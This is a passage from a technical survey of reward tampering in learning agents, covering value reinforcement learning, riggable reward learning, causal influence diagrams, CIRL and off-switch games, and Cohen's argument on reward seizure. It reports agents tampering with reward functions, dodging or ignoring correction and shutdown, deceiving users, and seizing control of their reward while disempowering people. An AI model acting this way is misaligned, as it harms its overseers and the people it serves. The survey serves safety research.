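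If the constraint allowed the swap, the agent would lose on purpose, because the expected observed reward from losing would be 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (-1) = 1/3, compared with 0 from a neutral position. Everitt and Hutter list the value as -1/3 because they apply their theorem to an action it does not cover. This error does not affect the theorem. The corrected reading also fits their report that, in their experiment, actions that inverted the reward usually failed the test because the agent's prior was lopsided.

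If the two functions were equally likely, the swap would pass. The agent would expect a 1 half the time with or without the swap, and losing would be worth 0 either way. It would gain nothing from the swap in a single decision, but if it swapped anyway, it would learn the opposite of the truth.

### A reward maximiser with some actions forbidden

The proof that VRL amounts to reward maximisation covers every action, so the constrained agent chooses the permitted action with the highest expected observed reward. An ordinary reinforcement learner with the same model of the world and the same list of forbidden actions would make the same choice. The constrained agent's beliefs about utility affect its choice only by determining which actions are forbidden.

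The theorem gives a second description of the same choice, because a permitted action's expected observed reward equals its expected utility. Section 7 discusses which description better captures what the agent is pursuing. In practice, though, the test provides all the protection, because the agent still ranks successful frauds highest and the test has to remove every one of them.

The accuracy of the test therefore matters. Suppose the test allowed the two probabilities to differ by up to 0.1, and the agent could arrange a fault that turned some of its -1s into 1s. It could then raise the probability of seeing a 1 after losing from 0.33 to 0.43, which would raise the value of losing from -0.33 to -0.13. Losing still wouldn't be attractive here, but the agent would prefer the faulty sensor to the working one. Everitt and Hutter leave open how well their results hold when B and C agree only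 approximately.

### The toy experiment

Everitt and Hutter tested the design in a simulation with 20 states. Each state combined one of five inner states with one of four sensor conditions: intact, inverted, stuck at the lowest reward or stuck at the highest. Rewards were whole numbers from -3 to 3, and the pool held ten utility functions built from constants, straight lines and sine waves. The agent could go directly to any state.

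The constrained agent began with B and had to work out C from it, using states whose sensors the experimenters knew to be intact. In the chess example, one lost position would be enough. The agent predicts a reward of -1 there with probability 2/3, and only u₁ assigns -1 to a loss, so C(u₁) must be 2/3. A neutral position would not help, because both functions give it 0. In general, each intact state gives one equation per possible reward. With ten functions and seven rewards, the agent therefore needed at least two states, and two well-chosen ones were sufficient.

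The ordinary reinforcement learner always picked a state with its sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent recovered C with high precision and chose only among permitted actions, and under most settings every permitted action led to an intact sensor. The simulation confirms that the calculation is feasible and that the test permits some actions. It provides little evidence about how the design would perform with a model learned from experience, because the agent started with correct beliefs about its sensors and could reach any state in one move.

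### What the theorem leaves out

The assumption that B and C agree is demanding. If an agent predicts that a win will bring a reward of 1 with probability 0.99, but its beliefs about utility imply a probability of 0.9, winning honestly fails the test. The test also covers every state that an action could lead to, however improbable. Taken literally, it forbids normal play if there is even a one-in-a-million chance that the sensor breaks along the way. Yet the theorem assumes that at least one action passes. Everitt and Hutter ask whether the condition could instead hold on average over states, but don't answer.

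An agent with no motive to tamper with its sensor may still do so. In the neutral position, it can fix the sensor at 0 without violating the constraint or losing anything. Everitt and Hutter assume that a sensor stays intact unless the agent deliberately tampers with it, and they expect the effort of tampering to deter the agent. They also expect such an agent to prefer better information about its utility function, and altering a signal can never make it more informative. But, as section 2 noted, information is of no use to an agent that decides only once. The theorem also does not stop someone else from rigging the sensor.

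The constraint can fail if the pool includes the utility function described in Section 2, which values the observed reward itself. That function always fits the rewards an agent receives, whether or not anyone has tampered with them, so rewards never count decisively against it. An agent certain of this function would predict a 1 from a rigged sensor and also believe that the rigged state was worth 1. B and C would agree, and the constraint would permit the rigging. Everitt and Hutter therefore require every function in the pool to ignore the state of the sensor. Alternatively, they suggest that functions that depend on it might start with too little probability to matter. Section 5 discusses whether reward data can ever rule out such functions.

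### Maximising the inner reward directly

Because observed reward can differ from inner reward, an alternative is to have the agent maximise inner reward, which Everitt and Hutter consider in an appendix. The designers would give the agent its prior C(u), its predictions B(s | a), and B(r | s, inner reward), which describes how the sensor in each state converts the number the judge sends into the number the agent receives. The agent could then calculate the expected inner reward of each action and choose the action for which it is highest.

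They think this would probably solve the wireheading problem outright, without forbidding anything. But they object to the third ingredient, because designers would have to specify, for every state the agent can represent, whether the sensor is working and, if it isn't, what it does to the signal. They fear that this knowledge, which the consistency test doesn't require, will be too hard to provide in most settings.

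For a single decision, the agent could do without the third ingredient. Designers could build it to directly maximise the expected inner reward of an action, Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s), which is the formula in the no-wireheading theorem. But this causes problems when the agent has to act again. An agent with a fixed C learns nothing from its rewards. If C changes after each reward, and the agent always maximises average utility under its current C, then its goal changes at every step. A later version of itself with different beliefs will do the wrong things by its current goal, so the agent would try to avoid learning, and in the extreme case would remove its own ability to learn. The agent that refused to ask about cakes had this problem, because it judged its future actions by its present beliefs. The VRL formula avoids the problem by scoring each state with the beliefs the agent will have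 after it receives the reward.

### When the agent acts more than once

Everitt and Hutter's theorem covers one action and one reward. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) extends the constraint to agents that learn as they act. In these agents, a separate reward predictor estimates the true reward function from data, but it may treat unreliable data as reliable. Before adopting a policy, the agent forecasts what data the policy would produce and what the predictor would infer from them. The agent may adopt the policy only if, for every candidate reward function, the predictor's expected future belief equals its current belief. Under some assumptions, an agent restricted to such policies has no incentive to mislead the predictor to get higher rewards.

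The test gives the wrong result when the agent can foresee what the predictor will learn. Suppose a user is going to ask for tea, and the agent knows this but the predictor doesn't. Any policy that lets the user speak fails the test, because it will shift the predictor's belief in a direction the agent can foresee, while a policy of keeping the user quiet passes because it leaves the belief unchanged. Everitt and Hutter warn that there may be no acceptable policy in such cases, and suggest comparing each policy with the result of some default policy instead of with the current belief. They later replaced this report with the causal analysis described in section 4.

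A deeper weakness is that an agent can leave its average belief unchanged and still corrupt what it learns. Armstrong (2016), in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, imagines an agent that learns its values by questioning people. It could build a robot that rewires people to give one of two answers at random, or one that predicts their answer and rewires them to give the opposite. If both answers were equally likely to begin with, either robot would leave them equally likely.

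*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows how an agent could profit from this. The paper calls a learning process unriggable if, at every point, the agent's policy makes no difference to the reward function it expects to end up with. The expected reward function is then a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. In the paper's example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its reward function will favour the side it plays. Before the toss, it can invert the reward, so that it gets 1 if its own side loses. Either way, it has an even chance of ending up with the function that rewards a white win, so the process is unriggable. But losing is much easier than winning, so the agent inverts its reward and loses on purpose. The sign-swapping sensor did the same thing to an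 agent with equal priors, but the chess agent acts after it learns and so can exploit the swap.

Armstrong had already found a gap of this kind in 2015 and proposed a stricter condition. The agent's expected belief in each utility function must stay the same whatever the agent does, both overall and given any fact h. In the chess case, let h be that the coin lands heads. Given h, the agent is certain to be rewarded for a white win if it does nothing and certain not to be if it inverts the reward, so the stricter condition forbids inversion. Armstrong was unsure how to build an agent that obeys this condition, and whether the condition might be too strong to be useful.

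The 2020 paper by Armstrong and colleagues offers a different standard, calling a learning process uninfluenceable if the environment alone fixes the probability of each reward function, so that the agent's observations can only reveal what was already the case. In its example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals a fact about the world. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, since both answers are equally likely whichever parent the child asks. But it isn't uninfluenceable, because in a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", which career the child becomes certain of depends on whom the child asks, and the two answers can't both be facts about the same world.

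Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid with simple agents trained by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. Money gave a banker a reward of 10, a stethoscope gave a doctor a reward of 1, and each step subtracted 0.1. The father stood closer to the agent than the mother did. The experimenters stipulated that the mother's answer was correct, and compared an agent that adopted the first answer it received with one that aimed at whatever the mother would say if asked.

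| What the parents would say | What the first agent does | Its true reward | True reward of the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | -0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same as each other, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 |

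In the first two cases, the agent can predict the answers, and it behaves like the agent that dodged the question about cakes. It crosses the grid to get an answer it prefers, or avoids one it doesn't. The third case is unriggable, and the agent does not scheme. It asks the nearer parent because that saves steps, and half the time that parent disagrees with the one whose answer counts.

A riggable process can also lead an agent to accept a loss by the standards of every reward function it might learn. If asking the mother lowered the child's reward by 1 under either career, and the child knew that she would say "banker" and the father "doctor", it would still ask her, because 10 - 1 is more than the 1 it could get as a doctor. It would accept the loss to end up with the easier reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises the value of an unriggable process never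 accepts such a loss. They also think that any process that people can modify while it runs is almost certain to be riggable, so designers who want this guarantee have to decide a great deal in advance.

Being uninfluenceable is not sufficient either. The same paper proves that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly defined over a larger set of environments, that leads to the same best behaviour. This is true even of the process that let the chess player throw its game, because some assignment of odd reward functions to environments would make throwing the game count as honest learning. The standard therefore protects people only if the designers have correctly described how feedback depends on what they want. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn this dependence from its data, because it never observes the true reward function. They add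 that the hardest part to describe is how feedback looks after the agent has tampered with it.

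## When does an agent have no motive to influence its feedback?

Value reinforcement learning protects an agent's evidence by forbidding some actions. The alternative is to choose an objective that gives the agent no reason to influence its feedback. To find such objectives, Everitt and colleagues draw each design as a causal influence diagram (see section 2) and look for paths from the agent's actions to its reward.

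### The path rule

In a causal influence diagram, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the utility it maximises and circles for everything else. An arrow from X to a circle or diamond means that X may affect it. An arrow from X to a square means that the agent knows X when it makes that decision.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to define what it means for an agent to have a reason to control something. Let D be the agent's decision, X some variable and U its utility. Imagine that the agent could choose how D affects X while all the other effects of D stayed the same. If that choice would make a difference to its expected utility, whichever optimal policy it follows, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. In symbols,

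E[U with X as it would be under decision d] ≠ E[U],

where both expectations take into account what the agent has observed.

They prove that a diagram with one decision allows this incentive if and only if a directed path runs from D through X to U. A missing path therefore rules out a motive, but a path shows only that a motive is possible, as section 2 noted. A diagram also doesn't measure a motive's strength, and it is only as accurate as the designers' knowledge of what affects what. *The Reasons that Agents Act*, a 2024 paper on intention, proves a similar rule: an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from the agent's decision to its utility.

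A system that recommends posts to maximise clicks may have a motive to change the user's opinions, because the posts affect those opinions and the opinions affect the clicks. The designers could instead reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Changes in the user's opinions would then not affect the reward. The posts might still change those opinions, but the system would have no reason to seek or avoid this side effect.

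Other remedies still leave the system a way to influence its feedback. A helper could point out an AI system's mistakes to the people who rate its work, but the raters still see the work before they score it, so the system can still gain by influencing them. Ward, Everitt and colleagues make this point, and add that penalising any change in a user's preferences gives the system a reason to stop the user from developing new interests.

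A second rule is that if a variable affects utility only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) distinguishes this incentive for information from an incentive for direct control. For example, a driver who uses her fuel gauge to decide when to stop for petrol has a reason to wipe the dirt off it, but no reason to push the needle to "full".

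### Rocks and diamonds

In section 2, an agent on a small grid could fake its view of some diamonds. In another version of this world, it can change its reward function instead. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and at each step its observed reward is

(diamond parameter) × (diamonds in the goal area) + (rock parameter) × (rocks in the goal area).

Each parameter is either 1 or -1, and the agent can flip it by stepping on a particular square. The designers want diamonds, but by mistake the agent starts with a reward function that favours rocks. A user stands in the agent's path to the rocks. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects the parameters to 1 for diamonds and -1 for rocks. The designers assume that the agent won't walk around the user or step on the parameter squares, so doing either counts as tampering.

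Everitt and colleagues compare five agent designs, and each of their claims relies on up to three assumptions. Feedback here means either the reward function or the data that the user provides. It is private if it affects the rest of the world only through the agent's actions, and uninformative if it reveals nothing about how the world will change. Rewards are state-based if the value of a state doesn't depend on the feedback the agent receives in it. The table shows what an optimal agent of each design does.

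| Agent | Behaviour on the grid | Motive it may have | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward maximiser | Sets both parameters to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds | To tamper with its reward function (Claim 1) | None of the three |
| Uses its current reward function and plans for changes to it | Avoids the user and the parameter squares, and gathers rocks | Only to preserve its reward function (Claim 2) | Private, uninformative, state-based |
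| Uses its current reward function and ignores changes to it | Passes the user and gathers diamonds | None to influence its reward function (Claim 3) | Private, state-based |
| Direct learner | Visits the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds | Only to make the user's data more informative (Claim 4) | Private, uninformative, state-based |
| Counterfactual learner | Predicts what the user would have done, and gathers diamonds | Only to make its reward function more informative about what it would have been (Claim 5) | Private, uninformative, state-based |

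The standard agent's first action can affect its reward by changing the next reward function. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, the original and corrected functions both give a reward of 0, while a function with both parameters set to 1 gives 2. Everitt and colleagues mention only one case where the agent has no motive to change its reward function, which is when that function already gives every state the maximum reward.

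An agent that is unsure about the state of the world can still have a motive to influence its feedback. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a no-go result for naive reward maximisers that see only part of their world. Such an agent can shut itself down and receive zero reward from then on, or rewire its reward to a constant more than twice as high as any reward it could otherwise get.

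### Judging the future by the current reward function

Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into this problem, in 2007, while designing programs that could rewrite all of their own code. His solution was to let an agent evaluate possible futures with its current reward function. At time k, a standard agent maximises the sum of Rₜ(Sₜ) over future steps t, where Rₜ is the reward function at time t and Sₜ is the state. Schmidhuber's agent maximises the sum of Rₖ(Sₜ) instead. On the grid, it has nothing to gain by setting the diamond parameter to 1, because its current function will still count each diamond as -1.

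Like the belief-based agents of section 2, this agent may undo its own work. If the user corrects its reward function halfway through the task, it may push rocks into the goal area and later push them out to make room for diamonds.

An agent that plans for such changes works backwards from the last step. It calculates what it would do there under each reward function it might have, and uses the results to plan the step before. It therefore foresees that after meeting the user it would stop gathering rocks, which is bad by its current reward function. Its action now affects its reward through its next reward function and its own next action. The agent walks around the user so that it will keep gathering rocks, which is tampering even though it never changes the parameters directly.

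The agent that ignores changes to its reward function plans as though none will happen, like its counterpart in section 2, so its diagram has no path through the later reward functions. It sets off to gather rocks, passes the user on the way, and from then on pursues diamonds. It has no motive to seek this correction, so it would have gathered rocks if the user had stood in a far corner.

Both results can fail if their assumptions don't hold. If the reward function isn't private and others can read it, the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate. If the user's reaction to a change would reveal something useful about the world, an agent that plans for changes may change its reward function just to see the reaction. The agent that ignores changes doesn't have this second problem because it plans as though it would never look at its later reward functions.

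Which of the two is better depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let people change it. The learning algorithm may determine which one results by default. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action assuming that the best actions follow, may naturally ignore changes to the reward function, while some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may plan for them.

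### Learning the intended reward directly

An agent that ignores changes accepts correction but never prepares for it. A direct learner does prepare, because it tries to maximise the intended reward function, R*, without knowing what it is, and treats whatever the user provides as data about R*. Nothing the agent does can alter R*, so it can't tamper with its goal. It can influence the data, but the data affect its reward only through its own later decisions. By the second path rule, its only motive for influencing the data is to make them more informative.

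Suppose the agent can move one object, and thinks the user is equally likely to want diamonds or rocks. The right object is worth 1 and the wrong one -1, so a guess is worth 0 on average. If the user always answers correctly, asking first raises the value to 1. If the user is right only 80 per cent of the time, asking is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (-1) = 0.6. The agent would therefore give up to 0.4 of value to make the user's answers perfectly reliable.

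On the grid, the agent can only visit the user, but a more capable agent might forcibly interrogate her. Although R* presumably counts her distress as bad, the agent is still learning R* when it decides whether to interrogate her. Direct learning is uninfluenceable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense (section 3), so the agent can't choose which reward function it will learn, but it could still speed up its learning by harmful means.

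It is also easy to program this agent incorrectly. If it judged all possible futures by its current best guess about R*, it would be an agent that ignores changes. Like a VRL agent, it has to judge each future by what it would have learned in that future.

### Why the agent can't learn what its feedback means

A direct learner updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(R* | data) is proportional to P(R*) × P(data | R*, states, actions).

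The last term is the likelihood, which describes how the user's data depend on what the user wants. The agent can't learn this dependence from its data, because it never sees R* (section 3).

Suppose the user has asked for diamonds a hundred times. She might want diamonds and be telling the truth, or want rocks and always say the opposite. Each message is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the messages can't change their relative odds. The designers have to supply the likelihood. Section 5 discusses whether other kinds of data could help.

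*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) discusses a common model of people as noisily rational. In the Boltzmann version, the probability that a person takes an action is proportional to e raised to the power of the action's value. If asking for the right object is worth 1 and asking for the wrong one is worth -1, the user asks for the right one about 88 per cent of the time. An agent that begins undecided will be 88 per cent confident that the user wants diamonds after one request for them, and 98 per cent after two.

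Everitt and colleagues object that data may not follow this pattern if the agent has tampered with it. If a damaged microphone turned every request into "rocks", an agent that relied on the Boltzmann formula would treat each "rocks" as new evidence and soon become almost certain of the wrong goal.

### Asking what the user would have said

The counterfactual learner doesn't have to interpret the user's wishes. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with a message in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that someone wrote down an hour ago can't influence its goal. If it is told to maximise whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write the message itself. But if it is told to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody turned the agent on, it can still write a message but has no reason to, because its message isn't evidence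 of what would otherwise have been there.

In the general design, designers choose a safe policy that should have little influence on the user. The agent then maximises the sum of R̃ₜ(Sₜ), where Sₜ is the state its real actions bring about and R̃ₜ is the reward function the user would have given it by time t if it had followed the safe policy. On the grid, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned from exploration how the user corrects reward functions can work out that, under this policy, the user would eventually have given it a reward function that favours diamonds.

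Armstrong and colleagues show that this construction makes any reward-learning process uninfluenceable. They used it for the agent in section 3 that aimed at whatever the mother would say if asked, and the safe policy was walking to the mother.

This design also avoids the problem with the likelihood, because its target is the user's feedback, which the agent can observe, rather than the wishes behind it. If her way of giving feedback is learnable and is the same in the real and hypothetical worlds, the agent can learn from experience to predict what she would have done. But predicting a hypothetical history can take a lot of computation. Designers may also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" so that they refer to the right things in the world, a problem Armstrong and colleagues leave unsolved.

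A counterfactual learner can also ignore a real correction. Suppose it tracks mud across the floor while moving diamonds, and the user responds by adding a penalty for mud. If the agent had stayed beside her, there would have been no mud and no new penalty, so it ignores the penalty and keeps tracking mud.

### When the user is a player

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a form of direct learning in which the user is also a decision-maker. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward. The reward depends on a fixed parameter, θ, that only the human knows. If the robot learns that she wants coffee, it wants her to have coffee, rather than wanting coffee for itself. The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach the robot about θ and the robot a reason to learn.

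In one example, a human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot sees her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 - θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Acting alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expected her to act this way, and began with every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely, would conclude that θ was below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth 1, which is 0.02 less. But a robot that understands this choice as a sign of near-indifference will make 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

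Claim 4 doesn't strictly cover this game. The human's actions are the robot's data, but they also change the world, so the data aren't private. The robot may therefore want to influence her actions for reasons unrelated to learning.

More recent work on assistance games, the wider family to which CIRL belongs, gives some grounds for optimism. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that these games could remove incentives for deception found in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant installs software that a human needs for an experiment. The installation works half the time. Running the experiment is worth 1 if the installation has worked and -2 if it hasn't, so without more information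 her best choice is not to run it, which is worth 0. The best assistant turns on error logging, which reveals its own failures, because she can then run the experiment only when the installation has worked, for an average of 0.5.

But the same paper proves that an assistant with exactly the human's goals can have reasons to distort what she sees. Suppose she is choosing between two computers. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only a little about the brand. Both available computers are built around ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only her favourite brand. If the assistant makes one of them look as if it were built around graphics processors, her choice reveals which type she prefers, which the assistant needs to know for a later job. It misleads her to make her feedback more informative, as we would expect from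 Claim 4. Emmons and colleagues prove that this motive disappears if she plays optimally or can tell the assistant her preferences.

Human error can create another motive. In another example, one of two commands is better than the other, by either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual reveals which is better and by how much, while a short summary reveals only which is better. A Boltzmann-rational reader makes more mistakes when the options seem closer in value. The summary always leaves her expecting a difference of 4, and she averages 3.93 with it, compared with 3.86 with the manual. The assistant therefore withholds the manual.

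These models usually treat the human's preferences as fixed, but *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets them change from round to round. If an assistant's own actions could cause such changes, it could influence the intended reward, and direct learning would lose its main protection.

### When the agent ignores correction

An agent that wants only informative feedback has no reason to obey feedback it considers uninformative. If designers wrongly tell a direct learner that the user answers at random, it will learn nothing from her no matter how often she corrects it.

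*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a similar mistake can make a robot ignore a shutdown command. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 - 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or -50. In 10 per cent of cases, a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus. The faulty robot believes the risky action is worth at least 2 whatever θ is, so nothing it learned about θ from the human's orders would make it choose the safe one. In 5 per cent of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1. The resulting loss of 50 lowers the average by 2.5, which is more than the gains in the other cases can offset.

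A shutdown button worth 0 helps if the robot is hard-coded to obey it, but not if the robot can decide whether to obey. With hard-coded obedience, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one, for an average of 0.9. However, a faulty robot will avoid the place where the button works if it can. The error here is in the reward function, not the likelihood, but Carey notes that a wrong prior could cause the same problem. In each case, the robot's reasons for deferring depend on beliefs that the error has corrupted.

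Even an agent with correct beliefs may bypass the human if it knows something she doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that can see which operating system some code was written for, but not which system the human is running. Only she knows that. There are four equally likely combinations:

| Human's system | Old code | New code |
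|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | -5 |
| New | -1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, the human does best to agree only when she has the new system, for an average of 1. The pair does best when the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, for an average of 1.75. Giving the human more information can even make the best assistant ask less often. *Human Control* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a CIRL agent will shut down when it should. One condition is that the agent knows what the human has observed, which the assistant in this example does not.

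Blind obedience has drawbacks too. A self-driving car should let its owner take over in snow, but shouldn't let a child accidentally switch it to manual. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order in each round and uses all its orders to infer what the human wants. They prove that, with a correct model of the human, the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the human never makes mistakes.

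The result depends on the robot's model being correct. In the paper's simulations, a robot whose model left out some things the human cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. A robot whose model included irrelevant things obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards richer models and more obedience. They also propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order while checking whether its model can explain the orders. If it can't, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, a trial of ten orders improved the results of robots with incomplete models.

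Carey replies that the check can fail if the robot's model of the world is also wrong. Suppose a robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, and always performs the bad one when it means to copy the human. It would predict her orders perfectly, pass the trial and then do harm indefinitely. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The agent would also need no reason to remove the module.

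Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise that keeps the advantages of learning. The agent learns the intended reward but plans as though its current learning process will never change, so it has no motive to stop people from replacing that process. If it begins to ignore good corrections, the user can install a process that simply outputs the reward function she has chosen. The agent then plans without regard to changes in its reward function and can be corrected in the ordinary way. This works only if the replacement takes effect whatever the agent believes about the user. Carey requires the same of the shutdown module.

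## Can reward data show what the reward was about?

Designers who use reward as evidence hope the agent will work out what the reward is evidence of. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that rewards can never settle this. If people send a large reward whenever something about the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can prove that conclusion wrong.

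### The box and the camera

In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with an imaginary magic box. The box displays an exact measure of how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Because the box measures the right thing perfectly, a badly chosen reward function can't be to blame for what follows.

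Several hypotheses explain the agent's rewards equally well. The box hypothesis, which Cohen calls the distal model, is that the reward is the number on the box. The camera hypothesis, which he calls the proximal model, is that the reward is the number the camera records. Another is that the reward is the number that travels down a particular wire. These hypotheses all make the same predictions as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera.

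By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after some evidence are the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that the hypotheses gave to that evidence. Suppose the agent starts out 90 per cent confident in the box hypothesis, which is odds of 9 to 1. It then receives a hundred rewards, and each hypothesis gave each of them a probability of 0.7. The new odds are

9 × (0.7¹⁰⁰ / 0.7¹⁰⁰) = 9.

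A million more rewards of this kind would leave the odds at 9 to 1.

### From ambiguity to intervention

Cohen's further claim is that an advanced agent would end up seizing control of its reward. He gives six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
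3. It doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias towards the box hypothesis.
4. Experiments cost it little.
5. Its possible actions include some that would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. It can beat a weaker opponent at any game that it is possible to win.

Under the first three assumptions, the agent considers both hypotheses plausible and has a reason to find out which is right. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 a step. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent could hold a card reading 1 in front of the lens and earn 1 a step instead. An agent that gives this hypothesis a probability of 0.1 expects a test to gain it 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for every step that remains afterwards. If running the test means losing one unit of reward, the expected gain exceeds the loss once more than 25 steps remain. An agent that thought the camera hypothesis a billion times less likely than its rival, and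 cared only about its next five rewards, would not run the test.

The agent holds up a card, and its reward matches the card. It drops the box hypothesis and tries to control what the camera sees. People would switch off an agent they caught doing this, so it has to stop them from interfering. Cohen thinks it would keep using energy for small gains in security, such as raising its chance of perfect reward over the next million years from 1 - 10⁻⁶ to 1 - 10⁻⁷, while people want some of that energy to grow food. The last two assumptions imply that the agent can win this contest and probably will.

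### What the test can and cannot reveal

In the card experiment, the box reads 0.4, the card reads 1 and the agent receives a reward of 1. This shows what determines the agent's reward, but not what the people who built the box care about. The table splits the 90 per cent for the box hypothesis between two versions of it.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Reward it predicts | Probability after |
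|---|---|---|---|
| The box matters, and reward always matches it | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| The box matters, but a card can fool the camera | 0.3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| The number the camera sees is what matters | 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 |

The test eliminates the first hypothesis but leaves the odds between the other two at 3 to 1. Cohen's agent treats every reward as a correct report on its goal, which excludes the second hypothesis, so the experiment settles the question for this agent. A value learner that knows sensors can fail has no reason to reject the box hypothesis, but it can't rule out the camera hypothesis either, and more experiments with cards won't help it decide between them.

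*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes a more extreme problem, in which two states have different rewards but no observable difference, so no experiment can reveal which reward the agent has earned. The box and the camera do differ observably, and the agent can see that a card is in the way, but it may still not know whether anyone objects to the card.

### Objections to the assumptions

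Cohen accepts that some agents don't meet his assumptions. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on Earth that evaluates a simulated board, so the program would never investigate the more complex hypothesis. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards has little time to make up for the reward it loses by experimenting. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the second assumption. It judges each plan by the worst outcome that any of its plausible models of the world predicts, and asks a human mentor to act when every option looks bad. Seizing the reward is so novel that at least one model will predict disaster, so the agent doesn't try it.

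The interviewers raise a more basic objection, from Alex Turner's essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* and a follow-up to it. Training uses reward to select among agents, much as a breeder might pick the best-performing dog from each litter. The dogs don't need to know the competition exists, and likewise an agent trained this way doesn't need to have any hypotheses about reward.

Cohen replies that some tasks require an agent to find out what it should be doing as it goes along. An agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. Whatever that observation is, the agent can interfere with it. A chatbot that learned to seek the words "perfect, that's great" could interfere with its microphone. This is a good answer for agents that keep learning their goals after training, but a weaker one for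 a system whose goal is already fixed. Cohen grants that a narrowly trained system might simply want to win at chess. Section 8 covers what training produces in practice.

### Lowering the odds

If the data can't change the odds, designers can try to set them in advance. An agent that halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of length, as Hibbard's does in section 2, would put odds of about a million to one against a camera hypothesis that took 20 extra bits to write. But an agent that works in the world already needs a detailed model of computers and cameras, and Cohen points out that the camera hypothesis then needs very few extra bits.

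Low odds also reduce the motive to tamper without removing it. Take the value learner from the table, which gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 0.25, and suppose that its honest work keeps the box at 0.6. If it can hold up a card without neglecting that work, it expects

0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.7,

which beats the 0.6 from honest work alone. It holds up the card even though it thinks the card is probably worthless. It would stop only if the card lowered the number on the box by more than about 0.13. At odds of a million to one, a loss of 0.0000004 would be enough to put it off.

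Everitt and Hutter's rule (section 3) forbids any utility function in the pool from depending on the sensor. This would remove the motive, but designers would have to apply the rule to wires and memory cells as well as cameras.

Their VRL constraint offers some protection even if the agent still considers a camera hypothesis. The agent is certain that the card will bring a reward of 1, but its beliefs about utility give only a 0.25 probability that the resulting state is worth 1. The constraint forbids the card because these probabilities don't match. While the camera has a clear view, both hypotheses assign the same value to every state, so the constraint allows honest work. It restricts the agent to situations where the ambiguity makes no difference, without resolving the ambiguity itself. This protection depends on the agent's beliefs about reward and utility agreeing whenever the sensor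 works, and on the agent never becoming certain of the camera hypothesis.

### A theorem about corrupt rewards

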